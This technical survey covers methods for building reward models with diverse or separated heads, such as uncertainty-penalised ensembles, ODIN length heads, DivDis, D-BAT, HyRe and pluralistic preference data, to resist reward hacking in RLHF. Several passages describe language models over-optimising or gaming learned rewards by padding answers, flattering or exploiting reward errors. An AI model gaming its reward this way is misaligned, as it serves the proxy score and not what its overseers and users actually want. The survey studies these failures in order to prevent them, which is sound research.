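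Measurements during RLHF give better evidence. Zhai and colleagues tracked the language model's KL divergence from its starting point. The ordinary ensemble's standard deviation rose steeply while the divergence was below 50 and the gold scores were still high. It could therefore hardly distinguish good responses from those of an over-optimised model, whose divergence was between 50 and 100. With the nuclear-norm term, the standard deviation rose gradually throughout.

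Diversity alone did not prevent reward hacking, as the language model still over-optimised significantly when trained on the diverse ensemble's mean score. Subtracting a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from that mean eliminated the problem on the summarisation task, over four runs. The penalty lowered the ensemble's own score while raising the gold score, as one would expect if it steered the model away from overrated responses. However, Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty may discourage good but unusual responses.

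The final comparison shows a large advantage over ordinary RLHF, but the ordinary version also uses a single, fully fine-tuned reward model and no uncertainty penalty. Isolating the effect of the nuclear-norm term would require a comparison with an ordinary LoRA ensemble under the same uncertainty penalty. Scoring with the gold model is also a favourable test, because the same model relabelled the training data for the summarisation task. Real annotators could share biases with the reward model that such a gold model would not reveal. Like the experiments of Ahmed and colleagues, these tests date from 2024 and use models that are small by current standards.

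### Fixed random functions

HyRe, the method in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024), maintains disagreement without a penalty by adding a fixed random function to each head. On the training data, the trainable part of the head learns to compensate for this function, since their sum has to predict the labels. Elsewhere it isn't trained to compensate, so the random functions keep the heads' outputs different. Weight decay does not affect the random functions.

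A hundred heads add only 550,000 parameters to a model with 2 billion. But Lee, Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly encourage diversity and that the heads may collapse in some settings. Random functions also disagree about unfamiliar responses whether they are good or bad, so the disagreement can show that a response is unlike the training data, but not that the reward model overrates it.

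### Discarding a length head

If a developer knows which attribute a language model is likely to exploit, giving that attribute its own reward head is more direct than measuring disagreement. In *ODIN*'s experiments, discarding the length head before RLHF almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length, and the resulting language model improved significantly.

Human and automated judges also tend to favour long, well-formatted answers, so a higher score could simply mean that the language model had learned to write more. *ODIN* therefore varies the training settings and compares the judge's scores at different response lengths. A method is better if it scores higher at the same length.

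The token count is essential to this separation, since two heads that are uncorrelated with each other can both mix correctness and length. Even with the token count, a head that is uncorrelated with length can still reward or penalise it. If correctness $c$ and length $l$ in the invented example have a correlation of 0.8, the linear head that is uncorrelated with length is proportional to $c - 0.8\,l$. When a language model makes an answer longer without making it more correct, this head lowers the score. Discarding the length head has therefore replaced a bias towards long answers with a bias towards short ones. The remaining head also ranks about 30% of ordinary pairs differently from correctness, compared with about 10% for the original total $c + l$. It is a worse predictor on data like the training set, but it no longer rewards padding. Whether it produces better language models than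 the original total depends on how strongly RLHF exploits length. Separate ratings of correctness could show how much of the correlation is legitimate.

The method also protects only against the attribute it measures. If annotators favour flattery, that preference remains in the quality head, and a language model that can no longer gain reward through length may learn to flatter instead. To protect against attributes nobody has thought to measure, a developer needs heads that learn different explanations of the data on their own.

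### The coin or the right-hand wall

For example, an agent in a simple video game is rewarded for collecting a coin that is always at the far right of the level. The training data are consistent with both a reward for collecting the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand wall. More levels of the same kind cannot distinguish the two. If a new level has the coin in the middle, an agent that learned the wrong reward runs past the coin.

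A reward model with one head that rewards collecting the coin and another that rewards reaching the wall would be more robust. In the new level, the heads' scores would disagree, which would alert the developer. If the agent maximised the minimum of the two scores, it would collect the coin and then continue to the wall, satisfying both rewards. A single labelled comparison could also show which head is right.

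An ordinary ensemble is unlikely to contain both a coin head and a wall head. Neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits the data, so if the wall is easier to detect than the coin, every member may learn the wall reward. A diversity penalty on the training pairs does not help either, because the coin and wall rewards agree on all of them. Separating the two requires other data.

### Disagreement on unlabelled data

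DivDis and D-BAT, both from 2022, get that evidence from unlabelled examples outside the training distribution. Both train models to predict the labels on the training data and disagree on the unlabelled data. In the game, the unlabelled data could be pairs of recordings from levels where the coin is in different places, with no indication of which recording is better.

Unlike disagreement on the training pairs, disagreement on unlabelled data need not reduce training accuracy. Let $d = w_1 - w_2$ be the difference between the weights of two linear heads. If $d^\top\delta = 0$ for every training pair's feature difference $\delta$, both heads make the same predictions on the training pairs. They can still differ on unlabelled pairs where $d^\top\delta \neq 0$.

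Take one feature for the coin and one for the wall, which always have the same value in training. The correct total weight is 1, so any head of the form

$$r = a\cdot\text{coin} + (1-a)\cdot\text{wall}$$

fits the labels equally well. On unlabelled pairs, suppose the differences in the two features are independent with mean zero and variance one. Two heads with the weights $a$ and $b$ on the coin then have a mean squared gap of $2(a-b)^2$. An unlimited penalty would push $a$ and $b$ apart forever, through pairs such as $a = 10$ and $b = -9$. A diversity margin of 2 stops the push when $a$ and $b$ differ by 1. A little weight decay then favours $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, a pure coin head and a pure wall head. With a margin of 1, the weights would be about 0.85 and 0.15, so both heads would remain mixed.

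This construction is an illustration, not a published method. It recovers pure heads only because the coin and the wall are separate features and the margin is the right size. It also assumes that the two features are perfectly correlated in training. If their correlation were 0.99 and annotators judged only by the coin, the wall head would misrank about 4.5% of training pairs.

### How DivDis and D-BAT measure disagreement

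DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced for classification, uses several heads on a shared network. For two heads' predicted classes $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ on the unlabelled data, it minimises their mutual information:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_1, \hat y_2)\,\Vert\,p(\hat y_1)\,p(\hat y_2)\big).$$

Training minimises the mutual information between two heads' predictions, which is zero when knowing one prediction gives no information about the other. Maximising disagreement instead would favour a second head that always gives the opposite answer to the first, and such a head relies on the same features. A second loss term keeps each head from predicting one class for all unlabelled data. After training, a person labels a few examples on which the heads disagree most, and the developer keeps the most accurate head.

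Lee, Yao and Finn tested this on photographs of water birds and land birds. In their training set, every water bird appears against water and every land bird against land, so the background predicts the class perfectly. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where each method did worst. An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%, while DivDis reached 82.4%. Using labels to choose the ensemble's better member raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, so neither member was good at recognising the birds themselves.

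DivDis's advantage is smaller when the shortcut is imperfect. On the standard version of the bird dataset, DivDis reached 85.6% and an older method, JTT, reached 86.7% when both used labels for the bird-background combinations to choose their settings. Without those labels, DivDis reached 81.0% and JTT 62.5%. On a dataset of faces, DivDis reached only 55.0% with or without the extra labels, while JTT reached 81.1% with them and 40.6% without them.

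D-BAT trains its models one after another. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the first model normally and the second with an added penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled data. For two classes, the penalty is

$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the models' probabilities for the same class. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability of different answers if each model draws its answer at random from its own prediction.

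They prove that this works in a case much like the game. Suppose colour and shape both predict the label perfectly in training, and the first model uses only colour. If the unlabelled data contain the other combinations of colour and shape in equal numbers, the best second model uses only shape, because contradicting the first model where colour and shape conflict means following shape.

The table gives the accuracy on new images of the better of two models, chosen by validation accuracy. In the first three tasks, an irrelevant cue, such as the colour of a digit, predicts the label perfectly during training. The left half shows results with unlabelled images from the test distribution, and the right half shows results with other unlabelled images.

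| Task | Ordinary, test images | D-BAT, test images | Ordinary, other images | D-BAT, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 27.1% | 90.1% |
| Digit joined to clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 89.0% |
| Digit joined to vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| Birds | 86.0% | 88.7% | – | – |
| Everyday objects | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Tumour tissue | 80.3% | 93.1% | 80.3% | 88.8% |

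D-BAT's gains are very large when a shortcut predicts the training labels perfectly but fails on the unlabelled images. D-BAT made almost no difference on images of everyday objects, where the researchers planted no shortcut. On the images that joined digits to vehicles, most of the gain disappeared when the unlabelled images showed animals and other things instead of vehicles.

Pagliardini and colleagues also tested whether disagreement can signal unfamiliar inputs. They trained ensembles of four networks on five classes of images, using five other classes as unlabelled data. On images from a different dataset, ordinary ensembles often gave a class a probability above 90%, whereas most D-BAT probabilities were below 70%. D-BAT's accuracy on familiar classes was 91.2%, compared with 92% for the ordinary ensemble. Separation can therefore make an ensemble less overconfident with little loss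 of accuracy, at least when the unlabelled data resemble the inputs it later receives.

### When separation finds the wrong alternative

A second head can satisfy these penalties without learning a useful alternative. If it can easily tell unlabelled examples from training data, it can give the usual answers on the training data and reverse them on everything else. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Reward heads could have this problem if the unlabelled responses came from a different language model with a recognisable style. The heads would then disagree about every response from that model, and their disagreement would indicate only where the response came from.

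It also matters how often the rewards conflict in the unlabelled data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, showed that DivDis and D-BAT need different unlabelled data. (OOD stands for "out of distribution".) Suppose the first head in the game has learned the wall reward. If the coin and wall rewards conflict on every unlabelled pair, D-BAT's second head learns the coin reward, because disagreeing with the first head on every pair means following the coin. If they conflict on only half of the pairs, D-BAT still favours disagreement on all of them, so the second head learns to avoid the wall.

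DivDis has the opposite requirement. Its penalty is smallest when the heads' predictions are independent, which for two equally common answers means they disagree on half of the pairs. It finds a mixture of coin and wall in the first case and the coin head in the second. On images of digits joined to vehicles, moving away from the conditions where a method works best lowered its accuracy by up to 30 points.

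A diversity margin could remove the push towards excessive disagreement. If the coin and wall rewards conflict on half of the unlabelled pairs, a hinge loss that reaches zero at 50% disagreement doesn't penalise the coin head. But many other heads also disagree with the wall head on half of the pairs, so the margin doesn't identify the right one. A developer who knew the correct share of conflicting pairs would also already know a good deal about the missing reward.

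The network also affects which of the alternatives training finds. Benoit and colleagues found that accuracy fell by up to 20 points when they used the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining instead of the best. Changing the unlabelled data could make one architecture succeed and another do no better than chance, or the reverse. Learning more than two alternatives brought no meaningful improvement. These results are optimistic because the experiments assume that the developer always picks the best alternative.

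Separation on the training data has worked less well. In 2023, Taiga Abe and colleagues reported in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* that encouraging networks to make different predictions helps ensembles of small networks but harms ensembles of large ones. Large networks are already accurate, so forcing them to disagree mostly adds errors. Diversity can also rise without better generalisation through learner collusion, which Jeffares and colleagues found in jointly trained ensembles. Both results concern prediction accuracy, not reward hacking, but they are a reason not to assume that more diverse heads give a better reward.

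### Choosing among heads after training

HyRe shows how well reward heads cover different preferences when no penalty separates them. It starts with equal weights for all heads, then updates the weights using a few labelled comparisons from a new user or task. If head $k$ makes $e_k$ errors on these comparisons, its new weight is proportional to $e^{-e_k}$. With five comparisons, a head that gets all of them right receives about 7.4 times the weight of a head that gets three right.

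Lee, Williams and colleagues applied this to preferences for helpful and harmless responses, two goals that often conflict. The table gives the accuracy on each type of preference.

| Reward model | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.0% | 52.2% |
| Ensemble with equal weights | 66.3% | 50.9% |
| Ensemble reweighted for helpfulness | 68.4% | 51.2% |
| Ensemble reweighted for harmlessness | 64.2% | 57.7% |
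| Model fine-tuned for helpfulness | 73.0% | 32.6% |
| Model fine-tuned for harmlessness | 32.1% | 73.3% |

Reweighting for harmlessness gained 6.8 points, while fine-tuning reached an accuracy 22.4 points above the equally weighted ensemble. The heads therefore contained some variation related to harmlessness, but nothing close to a harmlessness head. Lee, Williams and colleagues note that reweighting cannot produce a preference that no combination of heads represents. In their simulation with conflicting annotators, larger random functions produced heads that matched individual annotators better, which suggests that more diversity can widen the range of preferences the heads cover.

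### Experts and noisy labels

A routed mixture may also make a reward more robust to unreliable labels. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on comparisons of simulated robot movements, many of them made by 100 crowd workers who apply different standards. The model has a router and four experts that share part of a network. With one expert, it is identical to an earlier model, PrefMMT.

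On six locomotion tasks, policies trained with the learned rewards averaged 77.4 with one expert and 84.3 with four. When Yuan and colleagues reversed an additional 30% of the labels at random, the four-expert model kept 88% of its original score and the single-expert model kept 74%. The gap between the models was negligible with only 10 annotators and grew with the number of annotators, which fits the idea that experts help to represent different standards.

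To prevent router collapse, PrefMoE adds a balancing term,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\bar g_k - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^2,$$

where $\bar g_k$ is expert $k$'s average routing weight over a batch. The term is zero when every expert receives the same average weight, even if all experts are identical, so it is not a separation penalty. Yuan and colleagues report that without it, one expert dominated within 1,000 of the 10,000 training epochs. They give no reward accuracy or policy score for that version, so the size of the term's contribution is unknown.

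Comparing one expert with four doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation either, because each expert adds parameters. Yuan and colleagues suggest that, on one task, one expert judges stability and another judges forward progress, but they don't report how much the experts' scores differ. They also argue that experts bring no benefit when annotators agree. They cite a medium-sized maze as a case where PrefMMT does better, but their results table gives 65.1 for PrefMoE and 60.4 for PrefMMT. A door-opening task supports their argument, with 74.7% for PrefMoE and 80.8% for PrefMMT.

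These experiments test robustness to noisy labels more than resistance to reward hacking. The policies learned from a fixed dataset of recorded movements, so they had little chance to discover new behaviour that exploits errors in the reward.

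## Can richer preference data separate heads without a penalty?

Richer data can separate heads by giving them different things to predict. Ratings of individual attributes do this most directly, because each head then has its own target. Rankings of several responses can reveal opposed tastes, and records of who made each choice can show which tastes the same person holds. All of these data are more expensive to collect than anonymous pairwise comparisons, and each type resolves only part of the ambiguity those comparisons leave.

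### What a vote share hides

Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses and 70% choose the first. The other 30% may have a stable preference for the second response, but they may also have chosen at random or broken a tie. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that anonymous votes cannot distinguish these cases. Their model assumes that people who have no preference but must choose do so by a fair coin flip. The table gives three populations that all produce the 70% share:

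| Population | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | People who would abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses the first with probability 70% | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always choose the first, 30% always the second | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always choose the first, 60% have no preference | 42% | 30% | 60% |

Count a choice of the first response as $+1$, a choice of the second as $-1$ and no preference as 0. Let $m$ be one person's average answer. Its mean $\mu$ across people is the overall preference, and its variance $\tau$ is the persistent disagreement. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of having no preference. Anonymous votes determine only $\mu$, which is 0.4 here. They are compatible with every combination that satisfies

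$$0 \leq \alpha \leq 1 - |\mu|, \qquad 0 \leq \tau \leq 1 - \alpha - \mu^2.$$

Asking the same people twice identifies $\tau$, because

$$P(\text{two people disagree}) - P(\text{one person disagrees with themselves}) = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Letting people abstain identifies $\alpha$. Determining all three quantities requires both kinds of data.

This matters for reward heads because only persistent disagreement justifies a separate head for the minority. The result assumes that, given a person's tastes, their second answer does not depend on their first. Annotators who remember and repeat their first answer would make disagreement look more persistent than it is. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data. They also treat each comparison separately, so a model that applies the same reward function to many prompts can sometimes learn more.

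### A target for each head

Wang and colleagues fit ArmoRM's heads to attribute ratings by minimising the squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert W^\top \phi(x,y) - \text{ratings}(x,y) \big\rVert^2,$$

where each column of $W$ holds the weights of one head. If the features vary in every direction, this loss has a single minimum for each head. In the invented example, ratings of correctness and length would therefore single out the two pure heads from the whole circle of uncorrelated pairs. Ratings also preserve information that preference labels discard. A pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same preference label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

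Ratings do not remove correlations between the attributes, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each ArmoRM head. The router could not cancel the heads' shared bias towards long answers because its weights are never negative. They chose each multiple so that the corrected score had a rank correlation of zero with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses. The correction can replace the bias towards long answers with a bias against them, as with *ODIN*'s quality head, and a head named "correctness" then no longer measures correctness alone. The correlation may also return on other data.

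ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, while the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its features scored 83.6. ArmoRM was more accurate on difficult chat comparisons (77% versus 65%) and reasoning (97% versus 86%), but less accurate on ordinary chat (97% versus 99%). ArmoRM also had additional training data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much separate heads helped.

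Preference pairs are much easier to collect than ratings. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combine the two in a model called SMORM. It places one preference head $w_S$ and several attribute heads $W_M$ on the same features and trains everything, including the features, on

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[\log\sigma(w_S^\top\delta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ratings}}\big\lVert W_M^\top\phi - \text{ratings}\big\rVert^2.$$

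The pairs and the rated responses can come from different datasets. With 40,000 pairs, 20,000 rated examples and a 7-billion-parameter language model, the average of the attribute heads scored 79.9 on RewardBench, compared with 66.0 for attribute heads trained on the ratings alone. Because the test uses the average of the heads, it doesn't show whether each head follows its own attribute more closely.

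To test robustness, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on one collection of preferences and optimised a small language model on prompts from another. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, which selects the highest-scoring of up to 405 responses. They scored the results with a gold model. With *ODIN*, the gold score rose modestly under best-of-$n$ sampling but fell during reinforcement learning. With SMORM, it rose under both and ended higher than with any competing method. Averaging two separately trained models, one for preferences and one for attributes, did worse under best-of-$n$ sampling than the preference model alone, because the attribute model was weak.

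SMORM's preference head worked about as well alone as it did averaged with the attribute heads. The ratings therefore seem to help mainly by improving the shared features, and the robustness does not depend on using separate attribute scores. To explain this, Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem that the average attribute score is at least $c\,r_S - \varepsilon$, where $r_S$ is the preference score and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. But the theorem assumes bounded features, so both scores are bounded. Any heads then satisfy the inequality if $\varepsilon$ is large enough, so the guarantee is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small.

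### Choosing among three responses

Ratings require a developer to decide in advance which attributes matter. Choices among three or more responses can reveal differences in taste that nobody has named. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, start with a population in which half of the people have the reward $\beta^\top\phi$ and the other half have $-\beta^\top\phi$. On every pair, the share choosing the first response is

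$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\beta^\top\delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-\beta^\top\delta) = \tfrac12.$$

If each person judges only one pair, a population that is sharply divided over length produces the same data as one that is indifferent to it, no matter how many people take part.

Adding a third response to a comparison can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose three responses have lengths of 1, 0 and −1 relative to the average. Half of the annotators use length as their reward, and half use its negative. Those who prefer long responses choose the three 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, and the others do the reverse. Across both groups, the long and short responses each receive 38% of the choices and the medium one receives 24%, whereas an indifferent population would choose each 33% of the time.

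Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem from econometrics that generalises this. One choice from each of infinitely many people identifies the entire distribution of tastes under the following conditions:

- Each person chooses among at least three responses.
- Rewards are linear in known features, which vary continuously around zero.
- Extreme tastes are sufficiently rare.
- People's tastes do not affect which prompts and responses they see.

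Features from a language model may not vary freely enough to meet the second condition.

Pairs still provide some information under these conditions. People with exactly opposite tastes cancel out, so pairs show how many more people hold each taste than hold its opposite. If half of a population judges by correctness and half by length, no two people have opposite tastes, and pairs can in principle identify both groups. In practice, this is difficult because the training signal for separating similar heads is weak.

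Chidambaram and colleagues tested the theory with three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated person made one choice among two or three phrases. An algorithm then grouped the people and trained a language model for each group. The table gives the accuracy of the best model for each personality.

| Training data | First opposite | Second opposite | Third personality |
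|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Grouped, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Grouped, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Known personalities | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped with the opposed personalities, but the improvement was only a small part of what came from knowing the personalities. Some of this small improvement may have come from the extra information in each choice, since choosing one phrase out of three ranks it above two others.

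### Longer rankings

A full ranking can also show which preferences occur together. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses, A to D. In one population, half the people rank them ABCD and half rank them BADC. In another, half rank them ABDC and half BACD. The rankings of any three responses occur in the same proportions in both populations. For example, half of each population ranks A, C and D as ACD and half as ADC. Only a ranking of all four shows whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

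Li and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. It selects the top response with probability proportional to $e^r$, then selects the next from the remaining responses in the same way. Adapting an earlier result, they show that rankings of $m$ responses cannot always identify a mixture of $k$ such models when

$$m \leq 2k-1.$$

The proof considers score patterns in which all responses but one are tied. A ranking's probability then depends only on the position of that one response, so each pattern produces at most $m$ distinct probabilities. With $2k$ patterns and $2k > m$, some weighted combination of their ranking probabilities must cancel exactly. Moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation gives two different mixtures with identical predictions.

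This rule applies to a single set of responses, to which each group can assign any scores, and it requires rankings of at least four responses even for two groups. Three are enough in the theorem because it assumes that each person applies the same linear weights to every prompt, so different sets of responses provide additional constraints.

MoPLEx lengthens short rankings without more human judgements. A language model generates extra responses, which are assumed to rank below all the original ones. A reward model's scores were consistent with this assumption for over 81% of the generated responses. Li and colleagues prove that adding at least $k$ responses with distinct scores makes the mixture identifiable, but their proof uses the probabilities of rankings in which generated responses come first. The guarantee therefore does not apply to the actual training data, which never contain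 such rankings.

The experiments are more encouraging. On UltraFeedback, each group corresponds to one of four rating criteria, and the researchers kept only prompts on which the criteria gave different rankings. MoPLEx assigned 70.9% of the rankings to the right criterion, compared with about 27% for three pairwise methods, including *MiCRo*, and about 25% expected by chance. On a dataset with 12 simulated demographic profiles, MoPLEx assigned 57.1% correctly, compared with 18–20% for the pairwise methods.

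The generated responses explain only part of MoPLEx's advantage. On UltraFeedback, MoPLEx correctly predicted 75.0% of preferences within each group, compared with 70.7% without the generated responses and 58–61% for the three pair-based methods. A version that split each ranking into pairs reached 71.6%. A single model trained on whole rankings reached only 63.3%, but it did better than MoPLEx on truthfulness (74.5% against 70.5%).

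### Linking one person's choices

Records of who made each choice provide similar information without long rankings. If the same person compares A with B and C with D, the two answers show which preferences go together. Each additional choice also adds evidence about that person's tastes. Suppose one head gives each of a person's choices a probability of 70% and another gives each 50%. A single choice favours the first head by a factor of 1.4, and ten choices favour it by a factor of 29.

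*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to train a small set of reward functions. Its simulated users label short robot movements as good or bad. A shared network first learns features from the movements without the labels, and the researchers then freeze it. After that, training alternates between assigning users to heads and retraining the heads, as in *MaxMin-RLHF*.

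Ordinary hard assignment trains each head only on its own users, so a head with few users can overfit. The leaky version gives user $i$ the following weight when training head $k$:

$$\omega_{ik} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if user } i \text{ belongs to head } k,\\ \nu & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\nu$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose there are 20 users with equally many labels and $\nu = 0.05$. For a head with two users, the other 18 provide 31% of the total weight. For a head with 18 users, the other two provide only 0.6%. The leak therefore mainly stabilises small groups. As $\nu$ approaches 1, all heads train on nearly the same data and become alike.

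Unlike a separation penalty, the leak pulls the heads together. They stay distinct because each head gives most weight to different users' labels. Kim and colleagues prove that the updates never worsen the training objective when group proportions are fixed, but this does not guarantee that the updates find the right groups. In experiments on simulated walking and running robots rather than text, the method grouped users more accurately than competing methods. When labels were few and noisy, its policies also served users better than one shared policy or a separate policy for each user.

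Even reliable groups may improve accuracy little if their preferences are similar. Chidambaram and colleagues used survey data to simulate users from four countries, giving each user 32 questions. Grouping users by their answers gave an average accuracy of 73.5%, compared with 73.0% for a single model. Training on the true country labels gave 74.0%, so better grouping could have helped little.

### Matching disagreement instead of requiring it

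Pairwise calibration uses the amount of disagreement among annotators as the target for the heads. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), give reward function $r_j$ a weight $\alpha_j$ and let it cast a vote for the response it scores higher. The weighted share of votes for the first response is

$$\hat p = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big].$$

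Training aims to minimise the average of $(\hat p - p)^2$, where $p$ is the share of annotators who prefer the first response.

Suppose ten annotators split seven to three on a pair. Two heads with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 match this split exactly if the first head prefers the majority's choice and the second prefers the minority's. If both heads prefer the majority's choice, the squared error is 0.09. If all ten annotators agree on another pair, the heads should agree on it too.

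If annotators split seven to three on half of all pairs and are unanimous on the rest, these two heads disagree on 50% of pairs. Heads that disagree on every unanimous pair and agree on every contested one would also meet a fixed diversity margin of 50% disagreement. If the annotators agreed on every pair, the margin would still push the heads to disagree, whereas calibration would not.

Calibration would create a minority head even if the seven-to-three split came from random choices. It also doesn't determine which heads to learn. If two pairs both split seven to three, the same 30% of annotators may dissent on both, or different annotators may dissent on each, and perfect calibration is possible in either case. Halpern and colleagues therefore aim to reproduce the vote shares, not to recover the true groups. They also note that pairwise comparisons cannot determine how often people would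 rank each response first in a larger set.

Small ensembles can come close to the target. If an ensemble copied the preferences of $k$ randomly chosen annotators, its expected squared error would be $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$, so 25 heads would be enough to keep this at or below 0.01. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, so Halpern and colleagues add one reward function at a time. They train each new function on the gap between the annotators' vote shares and the current ensemble's, then readjust all the weights. In the seven-to-three case, an initial head that votes with the majority leaves a gap of −0.3, so the next head learns to favour the minority's choice.

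They trained up to eight reward functions on each of four datasets. Ensembles of two to four had lower calibration error than any single reward function that casts all-or-nothing votes. The comparison is weak because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict that a response gets 70% of the votes, although it cannot represent the minority's preferences.

The reward functions also ranked new responses differently, even without a separation penalty. On a dataset where the average majority was 63%, the rank correlations between them ranged from −0.33 to 0.69. On Reddit summaries, where the average majority was 84%, they ranged from 0.22 to 0.50. The reward functions tended to be more alike where annotators agreed more, although the datasets also differ in size and task.

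### The costs, and the remaining uses of a penalty

Calibration needs several judgements per pair. With 40,000 judgements, a dataset can cover 40,000 pairs if one annotator judges each, but only 4,000 if ten do. Even ten votes give an imprecise estimate. If the true share preferring one option is 70%, the standard error is 14 percentage points. Rating each attribute separately also multiplies the work, although Shapira, Xiong and Singh argue in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* that judging one objective is easier than judging overall quality.

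Correlated attributes remain hard to separate even with ratings. If correctness and length have a correlation of 0.95, separating their effects in a linear regression takes about ten times as many examples as if they were uncorrelated. Collecting responses in which the attributes conflict is more efficient.

Linking choices to users raises privacy concerns. Clustering needs only a pseudonym, but a long record of choices about politics or health can reveal sensitive traits. Some purposes may require less information. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* reports that minimal information about annotators can bring substantial improvements, but that reliably learning the best single policy requires full feedback from each type of user. Asking someone the same question twice requires linking only those two answers. Three-way choices and pairwise calibration require no links between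 comparisons.

A separation penalty is still useful when a developer has only anonymous pairs and cannot collect more data. It can also help when the data distinguish the groups but training starts with nearly identical heads. The developer could then apply the penalty early, remove it, and check whether the heads stay apart. A small rated sample could help the developer choose the margin and name the heads. These combinations are untested. Richer labels cannot replace separation in ensembles that estimate uncertainty, because their disagreement is useful for responses that nobody has labelled.
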